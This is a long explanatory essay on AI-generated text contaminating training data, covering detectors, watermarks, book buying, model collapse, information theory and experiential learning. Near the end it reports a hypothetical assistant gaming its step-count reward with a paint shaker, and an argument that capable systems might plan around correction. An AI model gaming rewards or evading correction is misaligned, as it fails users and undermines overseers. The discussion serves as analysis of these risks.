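Some nonsense also gets through the filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. Two of the snapshots behind FineWeb contained 36 of these pages, and one ended up in the finished dataset. It included the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter gave the page a 98.5% confidence score for English. One page among more than 443 million is harmless, but it shows that a filter can work as designed and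 still accept meaningless text.

Detectors look for AI text directly, but a developer has to set them cautiously to avoid deleting human writing. *NormDetect* (2026) tested detectors under a strict limit on the share of human texts wrongly flagged as AI, such as 0.1%. Even an improved version of the Binoculars detector missed half of the AI text in tests that included paraphrasing and other ways of evading detection. If a collection had one million pages and a quarter of them were AI text, a detector with these error rates would remove 125,000 AI pages and 750 human ones. AI text would still make up 14% of the remaining pages.

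A looser detector setting would remove more AI text, but it would wrongly flag some kinds of human-written pages more often than others. At the setting Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that combined English with another language. Deleting every flagged page would therefore remove more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose screening whole collections instead of single pages, because errors on individual documents can then average out. Their score combines three signs of synthetic text:

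- a narrow vocabulary
- few rare word sequences
- unusually close agreement among three small language models about how predictable the text is

The score measures how much a collection differs from a sample known to predate chatbots. In the researchers' first test, the score was slightly less accurate than vocabulary alone at ranking collections by their share of synthetic text. The researchers had written the synthetic text for that test by hand, and its repetitive sentences were easy to detect from their vocabulary.

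The researchers also tested whether removing suspicious text helps. They mixed eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% synthetic and trained a model on it. Without any removal, the model recalled all eight facts in one version of the test and seven in the other, so there was no harm to repair. When they removed the most suspicious 75% of the collection, recall fell to six and five, because they had deleted some of the facts along with the synthetic text. The collection had only 37 pieces of text and the model saw each one many times, so the test provides little evidence about whether contamination harms large models. It does illustrate the risk of removing more text than is synthetic.

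### Watermarks and provenance records

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a model adds as it writes. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half, differently at each word, and the model slightly favours one half. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will pick words from the favoured half about 50% of the time. If a watermarked model does so 60% of the time, a 200-word text will contain about 120 favoured words. A human would reach that count by chance about 3 times in 1,000. For a 1,000-word text with 600 favoured words, the chance is less than one in a billion.

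Anyone with the key can easily recognise long watermarked texts. But paraphrasing can remove the pattern, short posts contain too few words for reliable detection, and a developer would need a way to check for other companies' watermarks as well as its own.

A *provenance record* is a signed statement, attached to a file, about who made it and how. Dolezal and colleagues suggest using these records to verify that a human wrote a text, because they think watermarks are easy to evade and detectors may become less reliable. However, a person can paste in AI text and sign it, and copying only the words does not copy the record.

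The EU's AI Act now requires companies to mark AI-generated content. Constantin's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026) and Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) report that the duties became binding on companies that make or use AI systems on 2 August 2026. A short news item, BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, gives 2 December instead, though both dates have now passed. Parliament approved measures to simplify the Act in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the later date may be the end of a grace period for systems already on the market.

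*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from Claude, and that experts reject the claim that watermarks make AI writing worse. Developers could use such marks to exclude AI pages from training data. The marks won't help them exclude the unmarked AI text that people have published since 2022, or text from models whose developers ignore the rules.

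### The market for older text

The surest way to avoid AI text is to use writing from before it existed. According to TMTPost, the news site 404 Media reported in July 2026 that AI companies were buying used books through ISBNdb, a book-database company. ISBNdb advertises books printed before 2022 as free of AI contamination. Orders ranged from 1,000 books to a million. The buyers had no preferred subject or author and did not seem to care about price. One bookseller's sales rose from about 20 books a week to several hundred.

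Anthropic bought millions of printed books for Project Panama, which began in early 2024 and cost tens of millions of dollars. Workers cut off the spines, scanned the pages and sent the remains for recycling.

These purchases are weak evidence that developers fear model collapse. ISBNdb profits from that fear, and books are valuable for other reasons, such as being long and edited. Buying books rather than pirating them also reduces legal risk. In June 2025, a US judge ruled that Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought was fair use. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies.

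According to TMTPost, many of the books bought in bulk are obscure, such as local histories, works in indigenous languages and self-published war memoirs. Scanning one of these adds rare human text to a training set. But if the scanned copy was the last one, the text survives only in a company's private database.

### Does AI text displace human text?

The share of AI text can rise even if people write as much as before. If people publish 100 pages and AI models add 54, the AI share rises from zero to 35%, while the number of human pages stays the same.

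Older text also remains available, because Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008. Visokay and colleagues used 30 snapshots from before 2022, which together contain more than 30 billion captures of pages with enough text to analyse, though many are repeats. Developers can keep using this text whatever happens to the web. In the experiments, models deteriorated much more slowly when researchers kept the original data.

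TMTPost cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that language models will have trained on all of the world's high-quality public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. After that, developers who want more human text will need to have people write it or get access to writing that isn't public.

Old text also goes out of date. No archive from 2021 contains the result of a 2026 election or the side effects of a drug approved last year. A model can learn about these from AI-written summaries, but only if someone has reported them first.

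AI text is now part of how language changes. Among the pages in Pew's samples that were published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026, and words typical of AI text, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency. A model trained on the recent web would partly learn how earlier models write, but it needs recent text to learn how people write now.

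Rare subjects are the most exposed to errors in AI-written text. If 50 people have written about a village festival, 500 AI-written travel pages that repeat one mistake will outnumber them ten to one. The same 500 pages would have little effect on a common subject with a million human-written pages.

Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text on the sites that other sites link to least. They estimate that AI wrote or edited 27.5% of pages on these sites, compared with 11.6% on the best-connected ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The poorly connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Such sites are often the only source of first-hand information about their owners.

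But a detector cannot measure how much first-hand information a page contains. If the rabbit breeder asks a chatbot to tidy up a description of this year's litter, the page may count as AI text even though its facts come from someone who was there. A page about rabbits that a chatbot generated from its training data to attract advertising would count the same way. The percentages therefore overstate how much human knowledge AI text has displaced, though nobody knows by how much.

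### Have models become worse?

No developer appears to have publicly reported that AI text from the web made one of its models collapse. This is limited evidence against the forecast, because companies rarely publish their failures and a developer that noticed a problem early could change the training data.

Hugging Face ran the closest thing to a public test. For each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, its researchers trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on 27 billion tokens. They estimated the amount of AI text by counting phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". These became much more common in snapshots taken after early 2023, yet models trained on the latest snapshots did well on standard tests. Hugging Face concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

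The test is also old. According to Visokay and colleagues, AI had written or edited about 7% of pages on .com sites in early 2024, compared with 29.5% in August 2026. Models trained on some snapshots were also much worse than those trained on others, for reasons Hugging Face could not identify, and these differences could hide a small effect of AI text.

Models have continued to improve. Those released in 2026 are more capable than their predecessors, and an internal OpenAI model has produced research-level mathematics. If the forecast means that each new generation will be worse overall, it has been wrong so far.

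This progress does not rule out damage from AI text, because developers also used more computing power, filtered their data more carefully and did more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect mainly pretraining, since the later stages mostly use other data. A model could therefore become much better at mathematics in those later stages while learning less about village festivals from the web.

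Standard tests would probably miss a decline on rare subjects, because an overall score or average test loss can hide it. If only ten of a test's 1,000 questions covered such subjects, even someone who looked at those ten separately could not tell whether a fall from four right answers to two was due to chance.

A better test would be to train two identical models, one on text from before 2022 and the other on an equal amount of text from after, then ask both about thousands of rare facts that have not changed since 2022. Hugging Face's experiment had nearly this design, but its standard benchmarks were not built to measure knowledge of rare facts.

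## Does distance from ground truth predict failure?

Developers who prefer text from before 2022 assume that data get worse the further they are from the events they describe. The same assumption would explain why readers' emotion labels can mislead a model and why chains of models deteriorate. Stated as an argument, it runs:

1. Each step between an event and its training record can lose information.
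2. Later steps cannot restore what earlier steps lost.
3. The losses therefore add up.
4. Some of the lost information matters for the model's task.
5. So a model is more likely to fail the further its training data are from ground truth.

A theorem supports the claim that later steps cannot restore lost information, but the theorem depends on an assumption that often fails in practice.

### The data-processing inequality

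Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have severe pain, and a doctor's note is right about this 90% of the time, whichever the answer is. If *e* is the error rate, the note supplies

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits about each patient, which is 0.53 bits for an error rate of 10%. A coder then works from the note alone and misreads it 10% of the time. The code is right if both people are right or both are wrong, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The table continues the chain with more steps of the same quality.

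| Steps from the patient | Records that are right | Information about the pain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 bits |
| 4 | 70% | 0.12 bits |

The *data-processing inequality* is the general rule. If *X* is the event, *D* the record and *Z* a model trained on the record, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

where *I* is the information that one thing supplies about the other. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the rule to a model that trains only on its own output. Each generation can know at most as much about the real task as the one before it.

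The rule permits a step that loses nothing, such as an exact copy. A step can also make information easier to use. Typing out a handwritten letter adds no information to the letter, but a language model can learn much more from the typed copy.

The assumption is that everything the model learns about the event comes through the record. Random choices during training do not violate this, because they contain no information about the event. An outside signal *S* does, and the limit then becomes

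*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *D*)

The last term is the information about the event that the signal adds to the record. Suppose the coder reads the note perfectly and also phones the patient, whose answer is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the note's. Together the two sources give 0.74 bits about the event, compared with 0.53 for the note alone. If the coder can enter "unclear" when the note and the patient disagree, the code keeps all 0.74 bits and is more informative than the note.

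### When a later record is better

Averaging is the simplest way to make distant data more accurate than close data. Suppose a resident who saw a flood estimates its peak height and is typically off by 20 cm. A hundred people who each heard about it from a different resident are typically off by 50 cm. If their errors are independent and unbiased, their average is typically off by only 5 cm, because it combines the information left in each report. The average of a hundred eyewitness estimates would typically be off by 2 cm under the same conditions. Averaging would not remove a shared tendency to exaggerate.

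Li, Sun and Deng saw both patterns in language models that grade answers. One judge checked 1,000 answers against lists of requirements, 16 times each, and its verdicts were the same all 16 times for only 24% of the answers. A model trained on its grades still did well on unfamiliar tasks, which the researchers attribute to the inconsistencies cancelling out. Another judge had to guess the requirements and trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It became stricter every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed.

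An expert can also correct a mistaken self-report. A patient may believe that a childhood rash means they are allergic to penicillin. If an allergist gives them a supervised dose and sees no reaction, the allergist records "not allergic". This record comes after the patient's report and a doctor's interpretation, but it is more accurate because the test dose supplied new evidence.

Counting steps from the truth adds little if someone must already know which step added information. A defender of the distance argument would need that knowledge to justify counting from the test dose, which could put the allergist's record close to the truth. Expertise does not always help. In the knee-pain study, the radiologists' grades left out something that the patients' own reports captured.

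Outside information can even improve most records while making some worse, as the coding rule that assumes type 2 diabetes does.

Synthetic answers that pass an outside test are a third exception. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). A proof that the checker accepts is valid no matter how many rounds of training separate it from human proofs.

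The more predictable a checker's verdict is, the less information it provides. If a model gets 40% of questions right, a perfect checker's verdict on each answer provides 0.97 bits. If the model gets 2% right, the verdict provides only 0.14 bits, because the answer was almost certainly wrong. A model therefore learns less per attempt from a checker on questions it almost never gets right.

### Networks of models

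A model trained only on synthetic data can also avoid collapse if its source is well grounded. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) worked out when models collapse in a network where they repeatedly train on one another's output. They divide each model's error by the error it would have if it trained on the same number of real examples, and they define collapse as this ratio growing without limit.

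Wu and colleagues draw an arrow from each source of data to every model that trains on it. A source with no incoming arrows is *stable*. It is either real data or a model that trained on real data once and never changes again. A model is *unstable* if it can't be reached from any stable source by following the arrows. They proved that a model collapses if it is unstable or can be reached from an unstable model. All other models do not collapse.

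The table illustrates this with the earlier house-price regression. Every model trains on the same number of examples in each round, and errors are scaled so that a model trained only on real data would have an error of 1.

| What the model trains on in each round | Collapses? | Error after 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own previous output | Yes | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
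| 90% real data, 10% output of the model above | Yes | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| Only the output of a fixed model that trained once on real data | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half real data, half its own previous output | No | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The model with 90% real data collapses, while the one trained only on a fixed model's output does not, so whether the data are synthetic doesn't determine whether a model collapses. But collapse here describes the long run, and for the first hundred rounds the model with 90% real data is the more accurate of the two.

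The proof requires several conditions:

- All the models try to learn the same thing, and their errors are random, with no consistent bias.
- Each source supplies at least some fixed share of the data for every model that learns from it.
- In the regression proof, the training sets grow more slowly than the number of rounds.
- For the models that escape, all the models would have comparable errors if they trained on real data.

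Wu and colleagues also extended the result to a broad class of methods that minimise average loss, provided the datasets are very large.

In simulations of 50 rounds, a single change to a network of five models and a source of real data greatly increased its errors. The network was stable while the first model was fixed, and no model's error exceeded five times that of its counterpart trained on real data. The researchers then let the first model learn from the second, which learned only from the first. The two formed a closed loop that fed all the others, and at least one model's error rose to more than 80 times its counterpart's, although one of the models still received real data directly. Image generators trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, which the proof does not cover, showed a similar contrast.

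A stable source can still be inaccurate. If a fixed model has a consistent bias, models trained on its output will learn that bias, and the theory's condition on random errors excludes this case. The theory also leaves out verifiers, which could stop an unstable model's worst output from reaching other models.

### Does synthetic data change what "ground truth" means?

The distance argument depends on the assumption that every training record represents some fact. Offenhuber (2025) questions this assumption in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*. Microsoft's Face Synthetics dataset consists of computer-rendered faces with random features, expressions and lighting. None of the pictures shows a real person, so there is no event from which to measure a distance. The faces also do not match the composition of a real population, and their variety may help a model to generalise. Offenhuber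 concludes that the quality of synthetic data depends on how well they serve a particular purpose rather than on what they represent.

He also finds that researchers use "ground truth" in three ways. Some mean the best available evidence about the world, and others mean whatever labels annotators or another model supplied. A third group rejects the idea of a single correct answer and trains models on the disagreement between annotators.

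One of Offenhuber's own examples suggests a reply. Researchers who lacked scans of rare brain tumours trained a detector on synthetic ones, and could then measure how well it recognised real tumours. The training scans represented no actual patient, but the test still depended on facts about patients. Offenhuber partly accepts this, suggesting that the need to correspond to reality moves from the data to the trained model. If the test data are synthetic too, a good score may mean very little, as in the medical experiment.

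Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that the reliability of synthetic data depends heavily on the assumptions about the world used to generate it. A program given the rules of Go can simulate millions of valid games without a record of any human game. Amazon once trained a hiring algorithm on past applicants' résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down women. To correct this with synthetic résumés, by contrast, the company would have needed to make assumptions about what successful women's résumés look like and whether the same qualities would predict success in a more balanced workforce. The synthetic résumés could be less reliable than the simulated games, even though they would be based on real résumés.

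Offenhuber's objection is strongest when there is no single fact to record, as when readers disagree about whether a joke is offensive. Perhaps a model should then learn the range of their reactions. But when readers disagree about what an author felt, there is still a fact to record, and the emotion studies show how often readers get it wrong.

### Should models learn from their own experience?

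Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, accept that contact with the world matters but doubt that human records are the best way to get it. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. Human records also cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. And if human experts score a model's ideas before anyone tries them, the model cannot learn strategies that the experts underrate.

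Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems learn mainly by acting and observing the results. A tutoring system could learn from students' exam results, and a health assistant from users' heart rate and sleep. People's reports still count if they describe consequences, such as how bad a headache is after treatment. The proposal would reduce the distance from ground truth by replacing an expert's prediction of an outcome with a record of the outcome.

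In their example, a system trained on the beliefs of 5,000 years ago might attribute physical events to spirits. More text from the same period would not correct this error. The system would have to test its beliefs against the world.

However, experience doesn't always show whether an action succeeded. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that many environments give no reliable reward, or give one only after a long series of actions. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Echo* with a tool that suggests code to programmers at Tencent Cloud. The logs recorded the tool's suggestions but not what it should have suggested.

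Dong and colleagues trained a code-suggestion model on programmers' own corrections. Their system recorded the text before and after the cursor and waited until the programmer had moved on. Another language model then cut the code left between those two points to a suitable length, and the system treated the result as the right answer. These examples were useful because people had corrected the code. Training on them raised the share of suggestions that programmers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%, although an accepted suggestion can still contain a bug.

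A measured outcome can also be a poor proxy. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* describes a hypothetical assistant rewarded for a user's step count. The assistant could increase its reward by attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker. The tracker would still measure its own movement accurately, but that movement would have nothing to do with the user's fitness. Health spending was a poor label for a similar reason.

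Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could correct such rewards over time. The essay's objection is that a sufficiently capable system might plan around attempts to correct it. Even if the correction works, it depends on people's reports. Silver and Sutton do not claim that experience and human data are opposites, and AlphaProof started from human proofs. Their argument supports adding new contact with the world more than it supports discarding human records.

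### Distance against other predictors

Distance does predict one kind of error well. Suppose every synthetic step shifts the data by the same amount *b* in the same direction. For a simple average or a linear model, the total is

bias = *b* × average number of synthetic steps behind the training data

This is why accumulation limits bias much better than replacement. After 100 fits, the average example has been through 4.2 synthetic steps under accumulation, compared with 99 under replacement. If half the data are real in every round, the average settles at one step.

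But the size and direction of the systematic error matter as much as the number of steps. Two steps that each add three points of bias do more harm than five that each add half a point, and a step that corrects an error reduces the total. A developer has to measure the bias to use the formula. A developer who can compare the final records with first-hand data can measure the total bias without counting steps.

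The average number of steps is a worse guide to random error. After ten rounds, three models in the network table are on average one synthetic step from real data, but their errors are 1.1 for the one with 90% real data, 1.3 for the one with half, and 2 for the one that learns from a fixed model.

Accurate labels a short distance from ground truth can also produce a bad model. Li, Sun and Deng trained a judge to recognise correct solutions, but all the correct examples came from a model that wrote long answers and all the incorrect examples came from one that wrote short answers. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training score kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving. The labels were right, so measuring lost information would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy began to rise again once the researchers balanced the sources.

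A continuing outside source is a better predictor of whether errors keep growing. In the networks that Wu and colleagues studied, the models that escape collapse are those whose average number of synthetic steps stays bounded, because stable sources keep supplying every route that leads to them. This version of the distance argument has an exception when a chain accumulates data, because the random error levels off even though the average number of steps grows slowly without limit.

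With a reliable check, the number of rounds can be almost irrelevant. In the regression Yi and colleagues analysed, the error that remains in the long run comes from the verifier.

Distance is still useful because developers can often estimate it from a dataset's documentation before they test anything. It is much more informative for comparing records from the same process, such as the second and fifth generations of one closed chain, than for comparing records from different processes, such as an allergist's test and a patient's memory.

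Finally, a task's *dependence on rare cases* can make records useless for it even if they are good enough for other tasks. A summary that never mentions a condition loses up to 1 bit of information per patient if half of all patients have it, but at most 0.08 bits if 1% have it. A model trained only on summaries that omit the rarer condition could not learn to detect it, even though the omission loses little information per patient.
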